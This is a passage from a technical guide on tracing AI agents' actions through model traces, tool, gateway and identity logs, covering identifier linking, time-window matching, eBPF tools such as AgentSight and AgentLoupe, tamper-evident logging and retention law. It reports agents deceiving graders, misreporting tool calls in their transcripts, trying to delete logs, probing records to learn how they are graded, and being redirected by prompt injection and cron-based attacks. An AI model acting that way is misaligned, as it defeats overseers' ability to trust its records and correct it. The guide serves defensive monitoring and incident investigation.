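The database's clock is about a third of a second slow, so its entry has the earliest time even though the change came last. Sorting the entries by time would put the change before the request, but the shared identifiers give the correct order.

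### Removing the token identifier

If the gateway and the MCP server don't log the token identifier, the investigator can still use the spans to connect the model's request to the database change. The run identifier also leads to the identity log, which shows that this run obtained a token for the clerk.

But no entry now shows that the gateway accepted that token for this call. The harness may have sent an administrator's key from its settings file instead, or someone outside the run may have sent the call with a copied trace identifier. The clerk's approval and the change to the record are both well documented, but the connection between them is an assumption.

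### Removing the trace identifier

If the logs have the token identifier but no trace or span identifiers, the investigator can still identify the person, the agent and the run. The token identifier connects the identity, gateway and tool logs, and the run identifier connects those logs to the model trace.

Finding the particular call is harder. If `run-5618` corrected 20 addresses with one token, the gateway has 20 entries that all contain `tok-d702` and `update_address`. The investigator can use the customer number to match an entry in the tool log to the model trace, unless the model requested the same change twice. The gateway's entries don't include customer numbers, so the investigator would have to match those entries by time. Obtaining a new token for every call, as Ping Identity's server does, would solve this but require 20 exchanges.

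For tools that change data, an organisation that can add only one of the two identifiers should start with the token identifier, because nothing else in these five entries can replace it as evidence of who authorised the call. If the trace identifier is missing, an investigator can often use the arguments instead, though this takes more work.

### Retries, parallel calls and sub-agents

When the harness resends a call after a broken connection, it should keep the same tool-call identifier and create a new span for each attempt. Two entries in the tool log with `call_Q7m2` and different spans then mean that the model made one decision and the harness attempted the call twice. Two transaction numbers in the database mean that the change happened twice. When the model reads an error and tries again, it makes a new decision, so the call has a new tool-call identifier.

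When a server requests more information before finishing a call, Model Context Protocol suggests that it put an identifier of its own in the `requestState` field to link the original request to the retry.

Parallel calls share a run, a trace and often a token, so only the span and the tool-call identifier distinguish them. Some harnesses create one `traceparent` for each exchange with the model and attach it to every resulting call. Parallel calls then reach the server with the same parent, and an investigator can't tell them apart by their identifiers. To prevent this, the harness needs to create a separate span for each call before sending it.

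A sub-agent needs its own run identifier and its own token, but it can share a trace with the agent that started it. Jannik (2025), in *AI Agent Observability, Tracing & Evaluation with Langfuse*, describes how the sub-agent's steps then appear beneath those of the agent that called it, provided that one service passes the trace identifier to the other. When the services can't do this, Langfuse can calculate a trace identifier from an external request identifier, so that each service gets the same value independently. This is useful for joining logs, but anyone who has the request identifier and knows the method can also calculate the trace identifier. A retry of the same request would also receive the same trace identifier.

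### Calls made after the run has ended

Some tasks legitimately continue after the run that started them ends. An MCP extension lets a server return a handle for a long task, which the client uses to check on progress. If the run ends before the task does, the model trace may contain the handle but not the outcome. The server should save the run and trace identifiers with the task and include them in the log entry it writes when the task finishes.

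Suppose `run-5618` ended at 10:45, but its token, `tok-d702`, appears in the tool log at 10:52. A script that the agent left running may have made the call, or someone may have copied the token. The investigator will notice the late call only if the launcher logged the end of the run. The launcher should also revoke the run's tokens when the run ends, although a server that checks tokens locally will accept them until they expire. Scheduled jobs should use their own credentials and log a field such as `started_by=run-5618`, so that any later use of the run's token stands out.

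## Matching records that share no identifier

Many logs contain none of these identifiers. Suppose 12 agents share the key `crm-key`, and the customer database's tool log records only the time, the tool, the arguments and that key. To find out which run changed customer 4471's record, an investigator has to rely on circumstantial clues, mainly the time, the arguments, the network address, the credential and, on the agent's own machine, which process started which.

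### Counting the candidates in a time window

Suppose a model trace shows that the harness sent a call at 14:20:05. The clocks may disagree slightly, so the investigator reads every tool log entry from 14:20:03 to 14:20:07, a window of plus or minus 2 seconds. The number of unrelated calls to expect in it is:

```
calls per second from other runs × length of the window in seconds
```

If other runs make 2 calls a second through the shared key, the 4-second window will contain about 8 of their calls, and an investigator who picks an entry at random will be right about one time in eight. If they make only 0.01 calls a second, or 36 an hour, the window will contain an average of 0.04 of their calls, and about 96% of such windows will contain none.

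These figures assume that calls arrive independently at a steady rate, but agents often work in bursts. If a scheduled job makes all 36 of the hour's calls in one minute, the rate in that minute is 0.6 calls per second and the window holds 2.4 unrelated calls. The investigator should therefore count the calls around the time in question instead of using a daily average.

Comparing a second field can sharply reduce the number of possible matches. The table assumes that one call in five uses the same tool and one in 1,000 has the same argument digest.

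| Clues | Unrelated calls expected at 2 a second | At 0.01 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 seconds | 8 | 0.04 |
| Within 2 seconds, same tool | 1.6 | 0.008 |
| Within 2 seconds, same digest | 0.008 | 0.00004 |
| Within 5 seconds | 20 | 0.1 |
| Within 5 seconds, same digest | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The last two clues can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because calls with the same customer number and address nearly always use the same tool. A digest adds nothing if every agent calls `list_open_orders` without arguments. A retry has the same digest as the first attempt and usually follows within seconds, so the digest can identify the run but can't show whether the change happened once or twice. Both systems must compute the digest from exactly the same text, including spaces.

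### Clock error

If the harness's clock can be wrong by up to 1 second and the server's by up to 2, the two can differ by up to 3 seconds. The window must then grow from ±2 seconds to ±5, which raises the expected number of unrelated calls in it from 8 to 20.

An investigator can often measure the difference between the two clocks and correct for it. Some calls are easy to match because their arguments are unusual, such as a customer number that appears only once that day. If the tool log's time is 2.8 to 3.0 seconds ahead for each of these calls, the investigator can subtract 2.9 seconds and go back to matching records within a narrow time window. The sample calls should come from close to the time of the incident, since the difference changes as clocks drift and computers correct them.

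Matching by time also requires knowing which moment a log records. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, records the time a request finished, according to the clock of the machine that handled it. A request that took 40 seconds therefore appears 40 seconds after the harness sent it, well outside a 2-second window. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* adds that the log files don't list events in any specific order, so an entry's position doesn't show when the event happened.

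Sometimes the model trace has no timestamps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test that replayed existing records of agents' steps through a monitoring program and found that none included them. The order of the steps may still help match the trace to the tool log. If the trace shows `get_customer`, `update_address` and `send_letter` for one customer, the investigator can look for the same three calls in the same order in the tool log.

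### When only one candidate is left

A single candidate can be the wrong match, because the right entry may be missing from the log while an unrelated one falls in the same window. If the tool log loses one call in ten, fewer than 1 in 200 single candidates will be wrong on the quiet tool, where the investigator expects 0.04 unrelated calls per window. If the expected number is 1, then 1 in 10 will be wrong. On the busy tool, where it is 8, single candidates are very rare, and nearly half of them will be wrong.

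The software in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tries to match each command that a model requested with the process that carried it out. By default, it searches at most 3 seconds after the request, and it records a link only if exactly one process fits. In tests with artificial records, the software correctly made no link when several processes fit, while a rule that always took the nearest one made false links. But when the researchers removed the true process and left a similar one, the software could link the wrong process, an error the paper calls false uniqueness.

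Monitors that check only at intervals often miss processes. Wong and Chen started processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. Checking every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and checking every 500 milliseconds caught none. The monitoring also added between 62% and 409% to the running time of their three test programs.

### Process ancestry, network address and credential

If the operating system's records show that the harness started a shell, and the shell started `clean_up.py`, an investigator can attribute the script's actions to that harness even on a busy machine. Process ancestry can't distinguish runs that share one harness process. It also fails when the agent hands work to a service that was already running, such as a database, because the agent didn't start that service. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the investigator needs both the number and the start time to identify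 a process.

A network address is usually weaker evidence. All the laptops in an office may reach an outside server through one address, and cloud providers reassign addresses between customers. If the tool log also has the caller's port number, the investigator can look for the same connection in the company's network records and often trace it to one machine. But one connection may carry calls from several runs.

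The shared key narrows the search to the 12 agents that were given it. If only one of them was running at the time, that agent is the likely source, but anyone using a stolen copy of the key would leave the same log entry.

An organisation that can't add identifiers can make these clues much stronger by isolating its agents. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) run each agent in its own virtual machine and record the system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Everything in the record then belongs to that run. In one test, a single action in the agent's own record corresponded to 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles. Running time did not differ significantly with the monitoring on. Giving each run a separate user account is simpler and has some of the same benefit.

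### AgentSight

AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, matches a model's outputs with operating-system events without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program attaches to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the functions that an encryption library uses to receive and send data, where it can copy the unencrypted text that the agent exchanges with the model. A second program records events such as starting a process, opening a file and connecting to a network address, and keeps only those from processes that the agent or its descendants started.

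AgentSight then links outputs to events with three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows the model's response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

Suppose the model's response includes an instruction to download `https://example.com/setup.sh`, and 200 milliseconds later a process descended from the harness requests that address. The address, timing and process ancestry all support a match, so AgentSight links the request to the response. A second language model then assesses whether the linked events fit the agent's task.

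Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. One is the prompt injection described earlier, in which hidden text made an agent send out a list of accounts. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. In another, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop. In the last, six coding agents worked on the same project. AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging and showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

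The researchers also timed three programming tasks, three times each, with and without AgentSight. It increased running time by 2.9% on average, with increases ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code.

The case studies show that AgentSight can produce a useful account of an incident, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often its links are wrong. They write that the three clues together definitively establish cause, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Two processes in the same tree can open the same file within half a second, and the clues would fit both.

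According to its documentation, AgentSight needs Linux with eBPF and administrator-level privileges. Programs such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI have the encryption library built in, so AgentSight must first locate the agent's program file. The captured data can include prompts and responses, so operators have to protect it.

### AgentLoupe

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, criticise AgentSight for following only the agent's own process tree and for working out the links afterwards from timing and similar text. Their example is an agent that an attacker has manipulated into writing a script and scheduling it with cron, the Linux job scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds, so AgentSight has no basis for linking the script's actions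 to the model.

AgentLoupe also uses eBPF to read the exchanges with the model, but it attaches a label to each action as it happens:

1. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives that exchange a number and labels the part of the process that sent it.
2. Any process that the labelled process starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file.
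4. A process that later opens or runs the file receives the label, whoever started it. Network connections can also pass labels on.

In the cron attack, the script file carries the label of the exchange in which the agent wrote it. When cron runs the script, the new process and its network connection receive the same label. Each new prompt starts a new label with a reference to the old one, which stops one label from spreading to everything.

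Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. For the cron attack, it collected 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model and linked the original request to the final network connection. In the other attack, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and, when given an ordinary request, ran a command that printed "hacked". AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

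The label also identifies a particular exchange with the model, whereas ancestry alone identifies only the agent. This extra detail takes some processing time. The table compares the added running time in the two groups' tests, which used similar tasks on different machines.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues |
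|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Bao and colleagues averaged five runs per task, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. With labelling turned off, AgentLoupe's overhead was at most 3.1% on each task, so labelling caused most of the overhead when writing code and compiling.

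The comparison on the two attacks is less complete, because Bao and colleagues leave a side-by-side test of such attacks for future work. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss the connections. This argument is convincing for the cron attack, because the later processes fall outside AgentSight's normal scope.

AgentLoupe can still make false links and miss real ones, and its developers haven't measured how often. If an agent adds one line to a shared settings file, an unrelated program that opens the file may receive the label even if it doesn't use that line. Operators can exclude certain files or let labels expire, but if labels expire too soon, AgentLoupe would miss a delayed attack. The labels are also stored in the memory of one machine, so if an agent posts a password in an issue tracker and an agent on another machine reads it, the label doesn't carry over.

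### Following files and following text

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent's actions through files without reading the agent's exchanges with the model. The software marks everything that descends from the agent, including files it writes and processes that later read them. In the main test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent monitoring script read it. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the connection in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of processor. They added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time.

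Agent-Warden avoids capturing private prompts, but its marks show only that an action is connected to the agent, so an investigator still has to find the relevant exchange in the model trace. When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden deliberately marks its parent too, whether or not the parent used the result, which creates some unnecessary links. It doesn't record programs that access a file by mapping it into memory, and its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts.

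Another approach is to trace text from a document the model read to the arguments of a later tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a system called NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 real connections and reported 16 false ones. Most misses involved text that had changed through repeated paraphrasing or that the agent had later recalled from memory. The false reports came mostly from cases where the document and the action shared a topic, or where the model could have already known the information. An account number copied exactly is therefore much stronger evidence of a connection than a sentence with a similar meaning.

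It is hard to say which of these systems makes the fewest mistakes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a survey that found no agreed definitions or test procedures for measures of how well such systems trace an agent's execution. An investigator should first test a system on a few harmless actions with known causes, including one that the agent didn't take.

### How strong a claim each match supports

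A match can show that two entries describe the same call, or that one process read another's file, but not why the model acted. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, makes this distinction explicitly. The software's links record how entries relate, and the paper doesn't claim that they explain a model's reasons. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, which replays a run under changed conditions to test whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted text.

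The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of match normally supports.

| Match | Strongest reasonable claim | Main way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential or network address alone | The caller had this key or used this network | Someone else had the same access |
| Time, with several candidates | The call may be one of these | The right entry is missing from the log |
| Time, with one candidate on a quiet tool | The run probably made the call | The right entry is missing and another fell in the window |
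| Time and distinctive arguments | The run very probably made the call | Another run had the same task |
| Process ancestry | This agent, or a program it started, took the action | Several runs shared the process |
| Label carried through a file | The process used a file that the agent wrote after a known exchange | The file's contents made no difference |
| Replays with and without a suspected cause | The cause made the action more likely | The replay differed from the original conditions |

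Wong and Chen build a similar caution into ExecWeave by grading the evidence for each finding. A direct record of a process making a system call can receive an A, but a link inferred from timing and matching commands always receives a D. The grade is separate from how serious the action was, so a finding that an agent deleted a database may deserve an immediate response even when the evidence is weak.

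*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter scale, as part of a design that nobody has yet tested as a working system. Correlations in a trace can only suggest hypotheses. A sealed record, with proof that nobody altered it or left out entries, supports a description of what it contains. A claim about cause also requires replays, and naming the person or company behind an agent requires confirmation from independent records in separate organisations. Few companies could meet this standard today. It is sensible for a lawsuit or a dismissal, but a match on time and distinctive arguments is enough reason to correct a customer's address or pause an agent.

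The risk of claiming too much is greater when a language model reads the logs. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two models the records of simulated banking agents, which had cited their sources with labels such as `in-3`. The researchers sometimes withheld the table matching labels to documents. In 28 cases, the source couldn't be identified without that table. One of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of them, 22 of them correctly. Someone who checked only the answers would have thought the model reliable, although the records it was given didn't support any of the 26.

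An investigator, human or model, should record the evidence for a match along with the match. For customer 4471, the finding might read: "The model trace contains a request to change the address to 21 Mill Lane. The tool log contains one call with the same arguments 0.3 seconds later. The two records share no identifier, and other runs were making about 2 calls a second with the same key." A colleague can check each statement and revise the conclusion if they find that a second run requested the same change.

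## Protecting and keeping the records

The finding about customer 4471 depends on one entry in the model trace and one in the tool log. If the agent could edit the trace file, or an administrator has deleted part of the tool log, a colleague could check every statement in the finding and still reach the wrong conclusion. An investigator therefore needs to know who could have edited or deleted each record. The organisation also has to keep the records until someone needs them, which may be months later.

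### Who could change each record

Someone can omit an entry, write a false one, or later change or delete a true one. The table shows who could do this in a typical setup.

| Record | Who could omit or falsify an entry | Who could change or delete it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model trace | The harness's operator, or an agent that can change the harness's settings | Administrators of the trace store, or an agent that can write to it |
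| MCP server's log | The server's operator, or an attacker who controls the server | The same people, unless the server forwards its entries |
| Gateway log | The gateway's operator | Administrators of the gateway's log store |
| Database audit log | Database administrators, who can often turn logging off | The same administrators, or an agent with their rights |
| Identity log | The identity provider's operator | The same operator, and administrators of any exported copy |

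The agent belongs in the table even when nobody has attacked it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of those agents tried to hide what they had done.

Bishop Fox advises forwarding log entries from MCP servers to another system. Doing this protects the other records too, provided that the agent's machine can add entries there but can't read, change or delete them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of the agents noticed they could edit the logs in their own working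 environment. They correctly concluded that these logs were not the authoritative record, though a few tried deleting them anyway.

### Why independence matters more than the number of logs

Suppose the company has five logs of an address correction, and one administrator's account can edit them all. Anyone who steals that account's password can put the same false entry in all five. Two logs are better evidence if no single account can edit both. If each log has a 1 in 100 chance of having been altered, the chance that both have been altered is 1 in 10,000, provided the two are independent, compared with 1 in 100 for all five logs under the shared account.

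Logs can also share a source. A harness might send the same span to a dashboard, a data warehouse and a security product, which gives the company three copies of one record. If the harness recorded the wrong house number, all three copies will contain the error. The MCP server's log is a better check because the server received the call itself.

Separate logs can share weak points that are easy to overlook. Staff may sign in to the gateway, the database and the log store through the same identity provider, so an attacker who controls that provider can become an administrator of all three. At least one copy of the logs should be in an account that doesn't depend on that provider. If one program collects all the logs, whoever controls it can drop entries from any of them. To find these weak points, it helps to list the accounts, machines and programs that could change both logs in each pair.

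In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI similarly recommends overlapping security controls that are independent of one another, and warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

The timing of a copy matters too. Wijk and colleagues worked partly from a copy of the shared storage the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to have altered much, because they saw no successful deletions and the agents had little reason to delete anything. But the researchers had no transcripts from the final days and couldn't rule out such changes. Regular copies to a store the agents couldn't reach would have let them check for changes directly.

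### Sequence numbers, write-once storage and hash chains

The easiest way to notice a missing entry is to have the server number its entries in sequence. A jump from 7 to 9 then shows that entry 8 is gone. If several copies of a server share the work, each needs its own count, and each entry should name the copy that wrote it. However, someone who can edit the log can also renumber it, and deleting the most recent entries leaves no gap.

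Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before a set date. This protects the records from an agent or administrator who wants to alter them, but some products have a mode in which an administrator with sufficient privileges can override the date. The organisation should check which mode it is using.

A hash chain makes changes detectable without preventing them. Each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, as in this log from an MCP server:

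```
n=1  prev=00000000  09:02:51  get_customer      4471  ok
     digest=4be1a09c
n=2  prev=4be1a09c  09:04:12  update_address    4471  ok
     digest=c27f5d83
n=3  prev=c27f5d83  09:06:40  export_customers  all   refused
     digest=81d60e4f
```

These digests are invented, and real ones are much longer. The server computes each digest from everything else in the entry, including the previous entry's digest.

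If someone changes the customer in entry 2 from 4471 to 4417, the entry's digest changes to, say, `5a90b3e7`, which doesn't match the stored `c27f5d83`. If they also replace the stored digest, entry 3 still contains the old one, so to hide the change they would have to rewrite entry 3 and every entry after it. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to an entry that no longer exists.

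But a program can rewrite an entire chain in seconds, since the methods for computing digests are public. Someone who doesn't control the log must therefore hold a recent digest. If the server sends `81d60e4f` to the company's auditor at 09:10, any later change to the first three entries will produce a chain that doesn't match the auditor's digest. Cutting entries off the end of the log leaves a shorter but valid chain, and the auditor could detect that too. Entries written since the last digest was sent aren't protected, so the server should send digests often.

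Even an intact chain doesn't prove that an entry was true. If the server logs "12 Mill Lane" but writes "21 Mill Lane" to the database, the chain will preserve the false entry.

An unbroken chain of log entries does not prove that the server recorded every event. If the server's code skips a call, the next call gets the next number and the chain stays unbroken. To reveal such gaps, the harness can number the calls in each run, and the server can log that number beside its own. If the server's log then has harness numbers 7 and 9 but not 8, an investigator knows to look for call 8 in other records.

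For most organisations, the best first step is to forward logs promptly to write-once storage under a separate account. A hash chain is worth adding when the log's operator might be a suspect, or when a customer or court needs to check the log without trusting that operator.

### Two statements about altered transcripts

Two reports on the Hugging Face incident, both from August 2026, appear to disagree about whether agents managed to falsify their records.

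Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which correspond to model traces, at OpenAI's offices. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, misreported some tool calls. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed cases they knew about.

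OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. (A grader is a program that scores an agent's work.)

The two statements are hard to reconcile if the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators. One possible explanation is that the graders and monitors read other logs. But Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI's grader for this test didn't check transcripts at all, and guessed that a grader that did would have used transcripts like their own. That guess is only weak evidence against the explanation, and it doesn't cover the monitors.

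Another possible explanation is that OpenAI used "affected" to mean that an agent had changed or deleted a stored entry. A transcript can misreport a call without such a change, because the entry can be false when first recorded. If so, OpenAI's statement is consistent with the investigators' findings. They also found no case of an agent successfully changing or deleting a stored entry, although they couldn't rule one out, and most of their transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

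OpenAI's statement also covers only attempts the company observed, and it comes from a general discussion of training and testing. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The two statements therefore don't necessarily conflict, but OpenAI's doesn't show that the transcripts were accurate.

A hash chain would not have exposed these false entries, because it detects only changes made after an entry is recorded. To find out what actually ran, an investigator needs a record from a separate source, such as the machine's operating system, and the agent must not be able to interfere with that record too.

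The agents' written reasoning also provided evidence. According to OpenAI, the models wrote very explicitly there about trying to deceive the graders. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in falsifying this reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. Other agents may be less open about deception in their reasoning.

### How long to keep the records

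The full set of linked records lasts only as long as the log that expires first. Suppose a company keeps its model traces and tool logs for a year but its identity log for only 30 days. After two months, an investigator can still find `tok-d702` in the tool log but can't find the approval for it.

Keeping logs for only 30 days is often not enough. OpenAI traced related behaviour by its agents back to 8 May. The alert that led it to discover their part in the intrusion came 72 days later, on 19 July. The outside investigators' last working day at OpenAI was 16 August, 100 days after the earliest related behaviour. If every log had expired after 30 days and nobody had stopped the deletion, the records available that day would have begun on 17 July, four days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

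Long retention is cheaper if the harness avoids storing the same text repeatedly. Suppose a run has 100 exchanges with the model, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Storing the full input each time takes:

```
2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 10,100,000 tokens
```

The new text is only 200,000 tokens. If the harness stores each piece once and keeps an ordered list of the pieces in each input, it can rebuild every input exactly while storing about one-fiftieth of the text.

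An operator who still can't keep the full text of every run can wait until a run ends before deciding whether to keep its text. Runs that changed data, included a refusal, used a new credential or ended in an error are good candidates for keeping. This is much better than choosing at random when the run starts, but some incidents begin with a run that looks ordinary. The operator should therefore keep at least a short entry for every run, with its identifiers, tools and times.

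### Copies held by model and identity providers

A model provider's copy of an exchange is valuable because the provider made it independently of the harness. But providers often delete customers' text after about 30 days, and some customers arrange for them not to keep it at all, which protects privacy but leaves no independent record. A provider may keep text longer if it suspects misuse or a court orders it to, but the customer may not be able to read it. If the harness relies on the provider to store the conversation, its operator should make a separate copy before the provider deletes it.

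The contract should specify when the deletion period starts, whether it covers backups, and whether the customer can stop deletion during an investigation. If a 30-day period starts separately for each message, the earliest messages in a long conversation can be deleted while the agent is still working.

Identity providers often keep sign-in logs for between a few days and three months, depending on the product and the price. An organisation that needs them for longer has to export them. An approval can outlast its log entry because a refresh token can work for months. If the clerk approved `address-helper` in March and the agent makes a bad change in September, a 90-day log will contain the latest token but not the approval. The company should keep each approval for as long as it remains usable, and then for the normal retention period. It should also keep the list that links user and agent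 identifiers to names, since `clerk-118` means little once someone has deleted the account.

### Personal data and secrets in the text

A trace of the address correction may include a letter in which the customer explains that she moved because of an illness. An agent that reads email or personnel files will collect far more personal information. Data protection law generally requires an organisation to have a purpose for keeping such material and to delete it when that purpose no longer justifies keeping it.

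Write-once storage and hash chains complicate deletion. A company can put only a keyed digest of the text in the permanent log and store the text separately. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the text, and the chain remains valid. The digest may still count as personal data if someone can link it to the customer, so it needs an expiry date too.

Prompts can also contain passwords and access keys, because a user pasted them in or the agent read a settings file. The harness should replace recognisable secrets with a marker before it stores the text. It can add a keyed digest of each secret, so an investigator can tell whether the same password appeared in two runs without seeing the password. Automatic filters miss some secrets, especially passwords that look like ordinary words. If a live key turns up in a trace, the company should revoke it, not just delete the entry, because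 anyone with access to the trace may already have copied it.

### Who may read the records

Only a small group should have access to the full text. They should give a reason for each request, and a log should record who read what. Another team should keep that log, since investigators could also misuse the records.

Agents should not be able to read the traces of other runs unless their task requires it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for records of other runs to try to learn how the grader worked. An agent that can read stored traces can find secrets in old prompts and a description of the checks it will face.

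Outside investigators often need to see information that should not be made public. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts at OpenAI's offices that OpenAI said were unredacted, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. They stated in the report whether any redaction had affected their conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, though the investigators still depended on OpenAI to select and supply the data.

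### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that only corrects addresses probably would not.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article adds specific minimum contents:

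- the start and end of each use
- the reference database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It doesn't expressly require the model's full input, the arguments of a tool call or a shared identifier, so a company could comply with the article and still be unable to link its logs.

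Two other articles set retention periods. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months would have covered the 100 days in the OpenAI case and is a sensible starting point for agents outside the Act.

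An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left the wording of these duties unchanged but postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) give the same start dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
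| Systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements, including those on logging, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the systems and conditions by 2 August 2027.

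Older systems may be exempt from the Act. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A private company could therefore buy a recruitment agent in 2026 and still use it in 2029 with no duty under the Act to keep its logs.

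## Finding incidents by comparing the records

Investigators usually open the logs after a complaint or a failure. Someone using a stolen token may cause neither, but their calls will appear in the tool log without matching entries in the model trace. A program that continuously compares the records can find these calls before anyone complains.

For each entry in the tool log, the program has to look up the token in the identity log and the call in the model trace. It also has to check that each call in the model trace has an entry in the tool log. It needs a list of runs with their start and end times, which the launcher can supply. It should run under an account that no agent can use.

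Entries often arrive late, so the program must wait before it reports one as unmatched. If the gateway forwards its log every ten minutes, a comparison after one minute would flag nearly every call. The operator can measure the delays for a week and choose a wait that covers almost all of them, say 15 minutes. A thief can copy a lot of data in that time, so for exports, deletions and payments, the gateway can instead check the token before the call and refuse it if it doesn't belong to a run in progress.

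### The main mismatches and their causes

| Mismatch | Innocent causes | Serious causes |
|---|---|---|
| A requested call with no tool entry | The clerk refused the call on screen, or the server lost its entry | Someone deleted the entry, or the trace reports a call that never happened |
| A tool entry with no run | A person used the tool by hand, or the harness wasn't recording | A stranger has the agent's token, or a script kept working after the run ended |
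| A token used but never issued | The identity log is late, or a second authorisation server issued the token | Someone forged the token with a stolen signing key |
| A token issued to no known run | The launcher failed to log a start, or an idle harness refreshed its token | Someone has stolen a refresh token, or an agent started another agent outside the launcher |
| A refusal followed by success under another identity | A supervisor made the change for the clerk | The agent found a more powerful key and used it |
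| A permission that the task didn't need | The clerk added a second request halfway through | Hidden instructions redirected the agent, or it took a route nobody intended |

When a requested call has no entry in the tool log, the database's audit log is the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If the address changed, the call reached the server but the server's log entry is missing. If it didn't change, something probably stopped the call earlier, and the harness or gateway should have recorded the refusal.

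When a tool log entry matches no agent run, the investigator can look at other calls that used the same token. If 40 came from the agent's usual machine and one came from another country, the token was probably stolen. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, offers an alert for an Amazon access token used from several addresses. The alert needs only one log, so it works even where nobody has linked the records, but it will also raise a false alarm when an employee takes a laptop home.

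A refusal followed by success is harder to detect automatically because the agent has changed its credential, so the program can't match the two calls by token. It can match them by run identifier if the server logs it for both. Otherwise, it can search for the same operation on the same object within, say, 30 minutes. Records from the agent's machine can strengthen the finding. Elastic recommends combining evidence that a process collected credentials with the cloud service's record of how someone then used them. Either event may be routine on its own, but an administrator's key that first appears two minutes after an agent opened a settings file deserves a prompt look.

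The program can detect unneeded permissions only by comparing them with what a task normally requires. For address corrections, the operator can list the tools that past runs used, perhaps `get_customer` and `update_address`, and flag a run that calls `export_customers`. Someone should review the list first, since past runs may include misuse. An open-ended task such as "research medical spending" has no short list of tools, but the operator can still flag actions that such research should never involve, such as creating accounts or writing files on someone else's server.

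### False alarms from lost telemetry

Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 calls a day, and logging faults lose 0.5% of the tool log's entries. One other call that day is unmatched for a serious reason.

```
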